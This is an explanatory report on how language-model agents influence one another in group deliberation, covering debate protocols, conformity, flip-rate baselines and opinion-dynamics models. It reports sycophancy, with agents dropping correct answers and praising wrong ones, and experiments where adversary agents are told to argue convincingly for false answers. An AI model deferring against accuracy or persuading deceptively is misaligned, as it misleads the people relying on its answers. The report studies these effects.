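# Social influence and persuasion among language models that deliberate in groups

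## What happens when language models deliberate, and where could their social habits come from?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In group deliberation, several agents, each a running instance of a language model with its own instructions, exchange messages about a question, may revise their answers as they read, and produce one answer for the group. The agents may run on different models or on copies of the same one. Some agents and some answers sway the group more than others, and explaining why requires knowing how the discussions run and how the models were made.

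The usual starting point is Du and colleagues' *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They had copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked it to update its own, which improved accuracy. The hope is that separate attempts contain different mistakes, so an agent that reads two other solutions may catch one it would have missed alone. Researchers have since used groups of models to grade other models' writing and to judge moral dilemmas. Becker's *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (2024) surveys 20 such projects, with uses ranging from story writing and logic puzzles to software development.

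The gains from deliberation aren't reliable. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models that newer ones have replaced. They compared each group's majority vote before and after discussion. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, all ten groups scored lower after discussion, though two of the losses were under one percentage point and well within the margin of error. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, one mix of Llama and Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%, a drop that is harder to attribute to noise. But the group with one agent of each model gained almost six points on the same test.

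### One discussion under two protocols

Wynn and colleagues give this sample question: if 24 = 2p, what is p? The options are A) 4, B) 8, C) 12 and D) 24. Three agents answer over two rounds, and a majority vote decides the group's answer. The agents communicate only through an ordinary script, which assembles a prompt for each agent at each turn, sends it to the model, stores the reply and pastes it into later prompts.

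Under the parallel protocol, all agents answer at once in each round and then read one another's messages. In round one, the script sends each agent the same prompt, which contains a general instruction to be a helpful assistant, the question with its options, and a request to explain the reasoning and finish with a letter. Suppose agent 1 skips a division and answers D, while agents 2 and 3 correctly answer C. In round two, agent 1's prompt contains the question, its own first reply, the full replies of agents 2 and 3, and a request to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and give an updated answer. Agents 2 and 3 get equivalent prompts. The script then counts the letters. If agent 1 has switched to C, the vote is three to nil. A change of answer is called a flip, and a change from right to wrong, such as agent 2 switching to D, is a harmful flip.

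Wynn and colleagues write the revision step as

$$g_i^t \sim l_i\big(P(q,\, o_i^t,\, g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

Here $g_i^t$ is agent *i*'s reply in round *t*. The model $l_i$ generates it from a prompt *P* that combines the question *q*, the agent's own previous reply $g_i^{t-1}$, and the other agents' replies from the previous round, $o_i^t$. The paper's experiments run this step twice after the opening answers, while the example here runs it once.

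Under the sequential protocol, the agents speak in turn, and each reads everything said before. Agent 1 sees only the question and answers D. Agent 2 would have answered C on its own, but it reads agent 1's mistaken reasoning before producing any answer. If agent 2 follows agent 1 and answers D, agent 3 will read two answers of D before giving its own.

| Turn | What the agent reads, parallel | What the agent reads, sequential |
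|---|---|---|
| Round 1, agent 1 | The question | The question |
| Round 1, agent 2 | The question | The question and agent 1's answer |
| Round 1, agent 3 | The question | The question and the answers of agents 1 and 2 |
| Round 2, agent 1 | The question and all three first answers | The question and all three first answers |
| Round 2, agent 2 | The same | The same, plus agent 1's second answer |
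| Round 2, agent 3 | The same | The same, plus the second answers of agents 1 and 2 |

A parallel group of three starts from three separate answers, while a sequential group starts from one, although both count three votes at the end. If both groups have the same models with the same first leanings, the parallel group opens with a majority for 12, and the sequential group may never reach one.

Models in a debate can speak in turn or all at once. *ChatEval* (2023), an early system in which models debate the quality of a text, calls these arrangements "one-by-one" and "simultaneous-talk". One-by-one worked best for ChatGPT with three agents and two turns. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) describes simultaneous talk as a way to cancel the effect of speaking order. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), the difficulty then moves to reconciling conflicting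 answers at the end. Some designs add another model that summarises each round for everyone, and what it keeps also influences the debate.

Studies also differ in how they word prompts and when they end the discussion. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the models debate until they agree or complete four rounds, with instructions to change their verdict if necessary but not merely for the sake of consensus. These instructions are quite different from a prompt that presents the other models' replies as advice.

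### How a text predictor becomes a participant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. The first produces a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it written by people. Given the line about 24 and 2p, a base model may well supply the answer, but it may equally continue with a second exam question, as exam papers do. Given the minutes of a committee, it will continue the way committees do, including who defers to whom.

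Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on sample conversations, then ask people to compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the kind that people chose. A second model, trained on those comparisons, usually scores answers in place of the human judges. Developers may also reward results that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. The resulting model is called an instruction-tuned model.

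Post-training also teaches models a chat format, in which special markers divide the text into roles. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, the assistant role holds the model's own replies, and the tool role holds the output of something like a search engine or calculator. Developers designed the common formats for one person talking to one assistant, so they have no separate role for another agent. Whoever writes the deliberation script often puts agent 2's message in the user role, where the model has learned to find requests from the person it serves. An agent that gives way to agent 2 might therefore be responding to it much as it would to a user.

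### Kinds of influence

Suppose agent 2 drops its correct answer, C, and moves to D. This is conformity if it moved because the others held D, whatever their reasons, in which case seeing only their answer letters would have been enough. It is persuasion if the content or style of a message changed its answer, such as a tidy derivation or a confident tone, even if the argument was bad. Sycophancy is agreement with a user or another agent at the expense of accuracy, as when agent 2's working still arrives at 12 but it endorses 24 and praises agent 1 for its careful analysis. The labels overlap, and a transcript alone often won't show which one applies.

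Asymmetric influence is about direction. One agent, position or opinion moves the others more than they move it. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions*, offer a compact way to write this down, in a simulation of three people estimating a number together. When person *i* speaks, each listener *j* shifts towards the speaker's estimate:

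$$x_j^{\text{new}} = x_j^{\text{old}} + w_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j^{\text{old}})$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ ranges from 0, where the listener ignores the speaker, to 1, where the listener adopts the speaker's estimate. The two members of a pair can give each other different weights. If the first estimates 100 and gives the second's estimate of 200 a weight of 0.7, the first moves to 170. If the second gives the first's estimate a weight of 0.2, the second moves only to 180.

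This kind of asymmetry needn't be a fault. In simulated groups with two good estimators and one poor one, the error was smallest when the poor estimator gave the good ones a weight of about 0.7 and the good ones ignored the poor one. Asymmetry becomes a problem when weight follows something other than skill. The model also attaches weights to people rather than to their arguments, so it can represent someone's influence but can't distinguish conformity from persuasion. Much of the work on language models has the same limitation.

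### The human findings that researchers look for in models

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the standard reference for conformity. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes groups of seven to nine students who matched the length of a line against three others and called out their answers in seating order. All but one were working with the experimenter. The protocol was sequential, and the real subject sat next to last and so heard nearly everyone else first. Asch told the majority to announce their answers clearly but not to argue with the subject, so he measured conformity with very little persuasion involved.

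The majority gave a wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. People make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time when they are alone. Asch's popular account, *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), reports that the 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their answers on those trials, though about a quarter of them never did. A single opponent had hardly any effect, but subjects made errors 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities added little. Having one truthful partner cut errors by three quarters. In interviews, some who yielded said they had decided that the group must be right, and others said they hadn't wanted to spoil the experimenter's results, so subjects conformed for different reasons even on a task this easy.

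Asch's finding has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. On political statements, the conformity rate was 38%. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average of 25%. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents its classics, points out that roughly two thirds of the answers under pressure were independent, which textbook retellings tend to leave out. A language model that yielded every time would therefore conform more than Asch's subjects did.

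A second body of work concerns who speaks first. Weisband (1992), in *Group discussion and first advocacy effects*, studied how the first position put forward influences a group's decision, and compared groups meeting face to face with groups talking through computers. The computer groups are probably more like language models, which have only text to go on. The idea may not carry over directly, because people in an open discussion choose when to speak, and whoever goes first may be the most confident or best informed, whereas a script can assign the first turn to any agent at random.

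Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, have found that people express agreement and disagreement differently, a pattern less dramatic than the pressure Asch studied but far more common. Anita Pomerantz (1984) showed that when one person offers an assessment ("lovely day"), others tend to agree promptly and plainly, but to delay disagreement and open it with "well" or a partial concession. Analysts call this a preference for agreement, meaning a regularity in how talk is organised, whatever the speakers privately think. Kuettner (2023) still describes agreement as generally preferred, with exceptions such as self-deprecation, where the polite response is to disagree, and notes some debate over how strongly a first assessment calls for agreement or disagreement in reply. Text that people write to one another presumably carries much of this pattern, and base models learn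 from such text.

### Where an asymmetry could come from

When an agent gives up a correct answer after two others contradict it, the habit could come from human text. Forum threads, meeting minutes, novels and interviews record many people giving way to majorities, and a network trained to continue such text would learn that pattern along with the grammar.

Post-training could also be the source of these habits. People who compare answers may favour the ones that agree with them or back down gracefully, and training then strengthens whatever they favoured. Du and colleagues remarked that their agents were "agreeable", "perhaps" because of post-training, but they did not test this. Models may therefore inherit human habits either from the text people wrote or from the answers people preferred. A habit learned from text should already be present in the base model, which is why comparisons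 between base and instruction-tuned models matter later in this report. Some post-training relies on rewards from an automatic checker instead of human preferences, and a habit that grew out of those rewards would not be inherited.

Another possible source is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. To predict the next piece of text, a transformer draws on a weighted mix of information from the pieces before it, a step known as attention. An answer that occurs twice in the prompt has two chances to contribute to that mix, and text in some positions may weigh more than text in others, whoever wrote it. Two Ds in the prompt could therefore raise the odds of a third without anything resembling deference. The effect counts as architectural only if it follows from how the network processes a sequence, whatever its training data. This condition is hard to meet because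 training also shapes how attention is weighted.

Finally, the cause may be the protocol, meaning the rules of the discussion. The script may have presented the other replies as advice, shown them to the agent before it had formed an answer, or kept the discussion going until everybody agreed. Voting can produce an asymmetry even without influence, because two agents that start with the same mistake will outvote the third even if nobody changes its answer. Protocol causes are the easiest to test, since an experimenter can keep the models and change the rules. But if the agent stops yielding under new rules, that shows only that the old rules were needed for the effect, and an inherited habit may have been needed as well. Similarly, Asch's subjects made almost no errors when they judged the lines alone, which shows that the group setting was needed for most of their errors but not that it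 fully explains them.

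## How can one tell that an agent was influenced by another?

Language models lack the clean baseline that Asch got from people who judged the lines alone. A model often changes its answer when it is asked the same question again or asked to check its work, even with no other agent involved. A count of changed answers after a discussion therefore includes both the changes that other agents caused and those that would have happened anyway.

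### The self-revision baseline

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change their answers without seeing anyone else's. Five copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete data for a second round. In that round, each agent answered under three separate conditions, starting each time from its own first answer. In the self-reflection condition it saw nothing from the other four agents, in the stance-only condition it saw their answers, and in the full-reasoning condition it saw their answers and reasoning.

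| What the agent saw in round two | Answers that flipped | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First answers) | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Nothing from the others | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

The 37% is a share of 5,200 agent-question pairs, five agents on each of the 1,040 disputed questions. It doesn't apply to GPT-4o's answers in general, because questions that split five copies of a model are the ones on which the model is least settled. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the self-reflection rate was 39% on disputed questions, while a similar request changed only 17% of answers across the whole set.

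Spontaneous flips seem to make up more than 37% of the flips in a debate. Of the 2,436 flips in the stance-only condition, 1,342 (55%) came from pairs that also flipped under self-reflection, though not always to the same answer.

Hao and colleagues therefore use a narrower measure, strict conformity, which counts an agent only if it keeps its answer under self-reflection but switches to a peer's answer when shown the peers' answers. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 pairs that were stable under self-reflection (29.3%), so the peers clearly had an influence. In a further 487 pairs, the agent kept its answer in both of those conditions and adopted a peer's answer only when it came with reasoning, which is the closest the design comes to isolating persuasion.

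The baseline depends on the prompt's wording and the model. On GPQA-Diamond, asking GPT-4o to "answer this question again" changed 8.8% of answers, while asking it to "reconsider" changed 16.7%. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, the flip rate under self-reflection was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. When Qwen3-Plus could see the other agents' answers, it flipped only 48% of the time. Subtracting the self-reflection rate from this figure would give its peers an influence of minus 26 points. Hao and colleagues suggest a more sensible reading, that seeing the peers' answers made the model's answers more stable, since it changes them very readily when asked to reconsider.

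### What a difference between flip rates hides

In a hypothetical set of 100 disagreements, 30 agents flip on self-review, 42 flip after seeing the others' answers, and 50 flip after seeing the others' reasons as well. The net increase of 12 flips with the answers points to conformity, since the agents saw no reasons. The further net increase of 8 with the reasons points to persuasion, although a longer prompt might have had some of the same effect.

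But 12 is not the number of agents that the answers influenced. Suppose 20 agents flip both on self-review and after seeing the answers. Then 22 flip only when they see the answers, and 10 flip only when they are alone:

$$(42 - 20) - (30 - 20) = 22 - 10 = 12$$

The peers' answers would have made 22 agents flip and kept 10 from flipping, so they would have made a difference in 32 cases. These counts can't be worked out from the totals of 30 and 42, which are compatible with anything from 12 to 42 agents flipping only when they see the answers.

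In the GPT-4o data, 1,094 pairs flipped only when the peers' answers were shown and 581 flipped only when they weren't, a net increase of 513. Some of these differences are due to chance. Three identical requests for a first answer on GPQA-Diamond produced different answers in 22% of comparisons, so even two self-reflection runs would have disagreed on many pairs. The net difference probably understates how many cases the peers affected, while the case-by-case count overstates it. Running each condition several times would narrow the gap between the two estimates, but Hao and colleagues ran self-reflection only once per pair. Strict conformity has the same problem, because an unsettled agent can keep its answer in one run and switch to a peer's answer by chance in the next.

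Flip rates also do not show whether the flips improved the answers. Of the 960 strictly conforming flips, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Among the 487 flips that needed reasoning, harmful flips slightly outnumbered corrections, 166 to 146. Compared with self-reflection, full reasoning made 107 majority answers newly right and 107 newly wrong. These 214 changes cancelled out, leaving group accuracy exactly the same, while the exchange of reasoning used 57% more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write).

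### Matching the effort and the extra text

The baseline for a longer debate needs as many rounds as the debate itself. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran three copies of one model through three rounds of debate on 2,400 questions. They then ran the same agents through the same number of rounds with the other agents' replies deleted from the prompts. The solo agents therefore had as many chances to reconsider their answers, but less to read. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small enough for the researchers to inspect their internals.

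Compared with a simple vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive 0.5 for Llama. Debate had a clearer effect on how often all three agents settled on the same wrong answer, which was higher than after solo reflection by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

Batra and colleagues also measured influence without counting flips at all, by asking how much independent judgment a group had left. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right on a question, three agents carry the error-correcting weight of

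$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent voters. The value is 3 when the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially split the group, debating agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, and solo agents between 1.70 and 2.10. This is good evidence that the agents affected one another, but it can't identify who affected whom. A group that follows one leader and a group that meets in the middle could both score close to 1.

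Deleting the peers' replies also makes the prompt shorter, and a long prompt may disturb a model whatever it contains. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, controlled for this with teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. One set of teams debated. Another revised alone, and a third received other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Each team then voted. These are the accuracies on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with awkwardly large numbers:

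| Model | One agent, one answer | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |

Someone who compared Qwen's debate only with a single answer would credit the debate with 33 points. Teams whose members never communicated gained 35.

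Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' messages, but they seem to have been mostly distracted by the extra text in the prompt rather than conforming. Unrelated reasoning accounted for 17 of the 28 points that Ministral lost relative to revising alone, and debate lowered agreement within its teams from 55% to 42%, whereas conformity should raise it. Qwen's results look more like conformity, because agreement within its teams rose from 73% to 84% with relevant messages but was 71% with irrelevant ones.

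The control isn't perfect. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that reasoning about another problem may still contain useful arithmetic. For Qwen, the unrelated material was also about a third shorter than the real debate. The Llama and Ministral figures come from only 100 questions.

A related test by Hao and colleagues shows why the 8 extra flips in the illustration might not all be due to argument. They took 500 cases in which GPT-4o looked susceptible and showed it one peer that asserted a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65% of the time. Adoption rose to 78% when they added generic text that resembled reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem, and to 87% with a plausible but wrong argument. The generic text had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, halving adoption from 24% to 12%, while the plausible argument raised it to 37%.

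### Shifts that the transcript doesn't show

A message can also influence an agent without changing its answer. Before a model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to each option, and the message may shift those probabilities while leaving the same option most likely.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks such shifts in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One or two agents try to persuade the rest of a policy statement over ten rounds. After each round, every other agent answers a seven-point agreement question, and the experimenters read the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to each option *k*. They combine these into a score between 0 and 1:

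$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6}$$

An agent that puts all its probability on the middle option scores 0.5. If 40% of that probability then moves to the next option up, the score rises to 0.57, though the middle option is still the agent's most likely answer. Across 4,400 runs, this probe detected shifts that the agents rarely stated in their posts, so someone who read only the posts would miss much of the movement.

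The experimenters logged which posts each agent saw but didn't assign them at random, so they treat links between particular posts and later shifts in stance as associations. The simulation also writes each agent's measured stance into its persona, which could help an early shift persist.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B, debate 50 opinion questions. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final choice matched their initial one in over 92% of comparisons.

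Qian asked the models to rate their agreement with their own earlier position statements. After a peer's objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, although the probability of its chosen option barely changed. In a separate comparison, ratings were lower after a peer's argument than after neutral filler of the same length, so prompt length is an unlikely explanation. Together, the two studies are strong evidence against using expressed agreement to measure influence in either direction.

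An agent's written reasons are poor evidence as well. Batra and colleagues took replies in which an agent had changed its answer, cut the agent off before it wrote any reasoning, and made it answer immediately. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of changes after debate, compared with 22.3% after solo reflection. For Llama the figures were 52.4% and 35.4%, and for Gemma they were 48.5% and 12.6%. So an agent could often give its new answer as soon as it had read its peers' replies, and its explanation came afterwards.

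Inserting neutral filler left Qwen's gap intact. Inserting reasoning about a different question shrank it from 43 points to under 5, but mainly because the solo figure rose to 48%. This makes the second control hard to interpret.

To test which parts of a peer's message influence an agent, Batra and colleagues compared the log-probability of the peer's answer with that of the agent's own previous answer, and then deleted parts of the message. For Qwen, the peer's answer alone multiplied the odds in favour of that answer by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. This seems to conflict with the results of Hao and colleagues, whose agents responded more to the answers than to the added reasoning. However, Batra and colleagues removed only the final-answer line, and a worked solution usually reveals its answer, so their figure for reasoning may include a good deal of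 conformity to the answer. Log-probabilities can also separate how strongly an agent favours the truth from how sensitive it is to pressure, which matters when comparing base and instruction-tuned models.

### A definition of asymmetric influence

None of these measures compares an agent's effect on another with the effect in return. The usual tool for that is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed for human groups. It adds an anchor to the listening weights that Moussaïd and colleagues used. An agent's next opinion is a weighted mix of its anchor and the current opinions in the group:

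$$x_i^{t+1} = \gamma_i\, a_i + (1-\gamma_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j^t$$

Here $x_i^t$ is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, for example the probability it gives to answer C, and $a_i$ is its anchor, which in the original model is its initial opinion. The stubbornness $\gamma_i$ runs from 0 to 1. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much *i* listens to *j* (the listener's index now comes first), and each agent's weights, including the one on its own current opinion, add up to 1. With no stubbornness, the equation reduces to the DeGroot model, an older rule of plain averaging.

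The full weight of *j* on *i* is $c_{ij} = (1-\gamma_i)\,w_{ij}$. Influence between the two is asymmetric when $c_{ij} \neq c_{ji}$.

Suppose agent 1 starts out giving answer C a probability of 0.9, and agent 2 starts at 0.3. Each divides its listening equally between itself and the other, but agent 1 has a stubbornness of 0.6 and agent 2 of 0.1. Agent 2's weight on agent 1 is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, while agent 1's weight on agent 2 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. After one round, agent 1 has dropped to 0.78 and agent 2 has risen to 0.57. If they continue, they settle at about 0.87 and 0.76. The average of those two opinions is a mix of six parts agent 1's starting view to one part agent 2's. An asymmetry of roughly two to one in each round has become six to one in the outcome, which is a reason to report both. (Studies of speaking order sometimes use a zero-sum measure instead, in which one agent's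 gain is another's loss.)

In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted a version of this model to groups of five agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or on one of two Qwen2.5 models. The equation fit the changing probabilities closely. The fitted weights varied a lot from question to question, so an agent's influence wasn't a fixed trait. On a typical question, a few agents dominated, and they tended to be the stubborn ones.

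That last result follows partly from the model's design. Once opinions settle, an agent with zero stubbornness contributes nothing to the final opinions, because its starting opinion no longer has any effect. Bause and colleagues also note that their groups consistently reached consensus, which the model allows only under special conditions, such as little or no stubbornness. The long-run shares may therefore rest on small and uncertain estimates.

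Fitted weights are hard to interpret for other reasons too. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) warns that they reflect both an agent's behaviour and the structure of the network, since an agent can't give weight to someone whose messages it never sees. The same paper notes that models may have leanings from training that are independent of their initial opinions, and the standard equation has no term for these. The estimates can still be informative. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the experimenters set agents' stubbornness to known values and recovered those values from the agents' language, even though each model distorted the opinions it expressed in its own way.

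### Estimating an anchor from a transcript

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, every update averages opinions within the group's starting range, so no opinion can leave that range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, observed agents whose opinions did leave it. In one run, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B began with nearly identical opinions on a medical case, and the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, well above any agent's starting value.

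They concluded that something other than the visible opinions was pulling on the agents, and replaced the initial opinion with an unknown anchor $b_i$:

$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t + \alpha\,(x_j^t - x_i^t) + \beta_i\,(b_i - x_i^t)$$

The first pull is towards the neighbour *j*, whose reply the agent has just read, and the second is towards the anchor. If an agent and its neighbour are both at 0.60, the neighbour's pull is zero, so if the agent still moves up, the anchor must be above 0.60.

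To estimate the anchors, Pokharel and Dantu had each agent list its five most likely diseases, with probabilities, in every round. They then used least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error, to predict each change of opinion from the gap to the neighbour, the agent's own position and a constant. The constant equals $\beta_i b_i$, so dividing it by the pull $\beta_i$ gives the anchor $b_i$. For example, a constant of 0.27 and a pull of 0.3 give an anchor of 0.9. When the pull is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies any estimation error.

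The anchor model has more free parameters than the standard models, so it was bound to fit better on the data used to estimate it. When predicting the changes in a run left out of the fit, it explained 44% of the variation for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 5% for the standard models. It did no better than the standard models for Qwen3-32B, and it did worse than guessing the average change for gpt-oss-20b. Even for Llama, the uncertainty range for an individual agent's pull included zero in 46% of cases. The study covers ten medical cases, with three runs of each per model. This is decent evidence that Llama-3.1-70B drifts towards something other than its initial opinion, but it doesn't show much about models in general.

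*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that most of its discussions were largely consistent with the standard Friedkin–Johnsen model, with Mistral Large as the exception. But the prompts in those runs invited agents to take their initial beliefs into account, so some of the agents' anchoring to those beliefs may have come from the prompts.

The hidden-anchor study can't measure asymmetry in influence between agents. It gives every agent the same weight α on its neighbour and arranges the three agents in a one-way ring, so no two agents read each other's replies. It also has no solo condition. Models often grow more confident or change their answers when they reconsider, and an agent that would have risen from 0.60 to 0.93 by itself would produce the same anchor in the fit. Running each agent alone for five rounds would show whether the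 anchor reflects anything more than self-revision.

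## How do numbers, status and style give some agents more influence?

Experimenters can test what gives an agent influence by keeping the listener fixed and changing who speaks to it. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one representative agent answer a question after reading the opinions of five peers. They varied how many peers were wrong, how capable the peers were, how much they wrote and in what style.

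The wrong peers, or adversaries, all had instructions to argue for the same wrong answer and to be convincing even if the argument was false. The other peers simply answered the question. By default, each peer gave its reasons in one sentence. The representative read the five replies in random order, since their position can also affect its answer, and answered without giving reasons. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, from BBQ (a test of social stereotypes) and from MetaTool (a test of whether a request calls for a software tool, and which one).

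### The size of the majority

In the first experiment, all six agents ran on the same model. These are the representative's accuracies on the science, mathematics and engineering questions of MMLU-Pro, which have ten options each:

| Model | No adversaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 32.5% | 25.5% | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.5% | 42.8% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
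| Gemma 3 12B | 38.2% | 37.8% | 34.2% | 20.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.0% | 39.8% | 37.2% | 30.3% | 22.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.7% | 57.7% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 15.2% |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Two adversaries lowered their accuracy by at most six points. Adding a third made the wrong answer the majority view and lowered accuracy by another 7 to 18 points. With five adversaries, Gemma 3 12B got almost every question wrong, even though random guessing would have scored 10%.

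The models did more than count votes. An agent that always took the most popular answer would have scored zero with three or more adversaries among its five peers, because three votes out of five always win. GPT-4o still got 41% right with three. Reading the answers of five honest peers raised GPT-4o's score on these questions to 53.8%, from 46.8% when it answered alone.

The prompts probably account for some of the decline. They instructed the representative to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and described its task as, for example, integrating everyone's perspectives into one conclusion. Going along with the majority is close to following those instructions. The prompts also instructed the representative not to explain its answer, which left it little room to work out a hard problem for itself.

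The experiment also changes two things at once, because each new adversary replaces an honest peer. Going from four adversaries to five therefore removes the representative's last ally. In Asch's experiments, one truthful partner cut errors by three quarters. On BBQ gender questions where the correct response is that the answer can't be determined from the text, Qwen2.5 14B was right 7% of the time against five adversaries and 57% against four. The one honest peer roughly halved its errors, but cut GPT-4o's by a quarter and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by only 12%.

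Extra reasoning gives some protection against adversaries. Ko and colleagues repeated the BBQ test with o4-mini, a 2025 model that works through a problem before it answers, and used GPT-4o for the adversaries. With no adversaries, o4-mini got 99% of the questions about race right. With five, it got 28% right where the text left the answer open and 72% where the text stated it. Against the same kind of adversaries, GPT-4o scored 24% and 52%. Reasoning seems to help mainly when the model can check the answer against the text.

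These adversaries were designed to be wrong, so the experiment measures how far a false majority can sway an agent, not how often majorities mislead agents in practice. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that repeatedly exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer influenced the others most, and communication improved accuracy.

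### A majority with nothing to be right about

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that up to a thousand AI agents could agree on one of two meaningless options without being told to agree. The work first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), and *Science Advances* published it in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

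Half the agents start with one option and half with the other. The options have arbitrary names, such as "k" and "z". At each step, the script picks an agent at random and shows it a list of the other agents and the option each one supports. The prompt calls these other agents its friends. The agent replies with the option it wants to support. It has no memory of earlier steps and doesn't see its own current choice. Agents don't give reasons for their choices, so any influence between them is conformity rather than persuasion.

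The options need meaningless names because models are strongly biased towards some words. When the options were "yes" and "no", the bias towards "yes" was too strong for the experimenters to correct. The bias was slight with arbitrary letters, and randomly swapping the two labels cancelled it.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by *m*, the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group. In a group of 50 that splits 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then approximately

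$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

β is the majority force. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option, whatever the others do. With the 30–20 split, the agent has a 60% chance of joining the larger group at β = 1 and a 77% chance at β = 3. Physicists use the same equation for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

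Below a force of 1 the group never develops a lasting majority. Somewhat above 1 it leans one way, but some agents keep straying. For everybody to agree at the same moment, the force has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, meanwhile, the measured force fell as the group grew. The size at which the falling force meets the rising requirement is the largest group likely to reach full agreement in a reasonable time. Since the force at that point equals half the logarithm of the size, one can work it out from the size:

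| Model | Largest group likely to agree | Majority force at that size | Chance of joining a 60% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | over 3.5 (at 1,000 agents) | over 80% |

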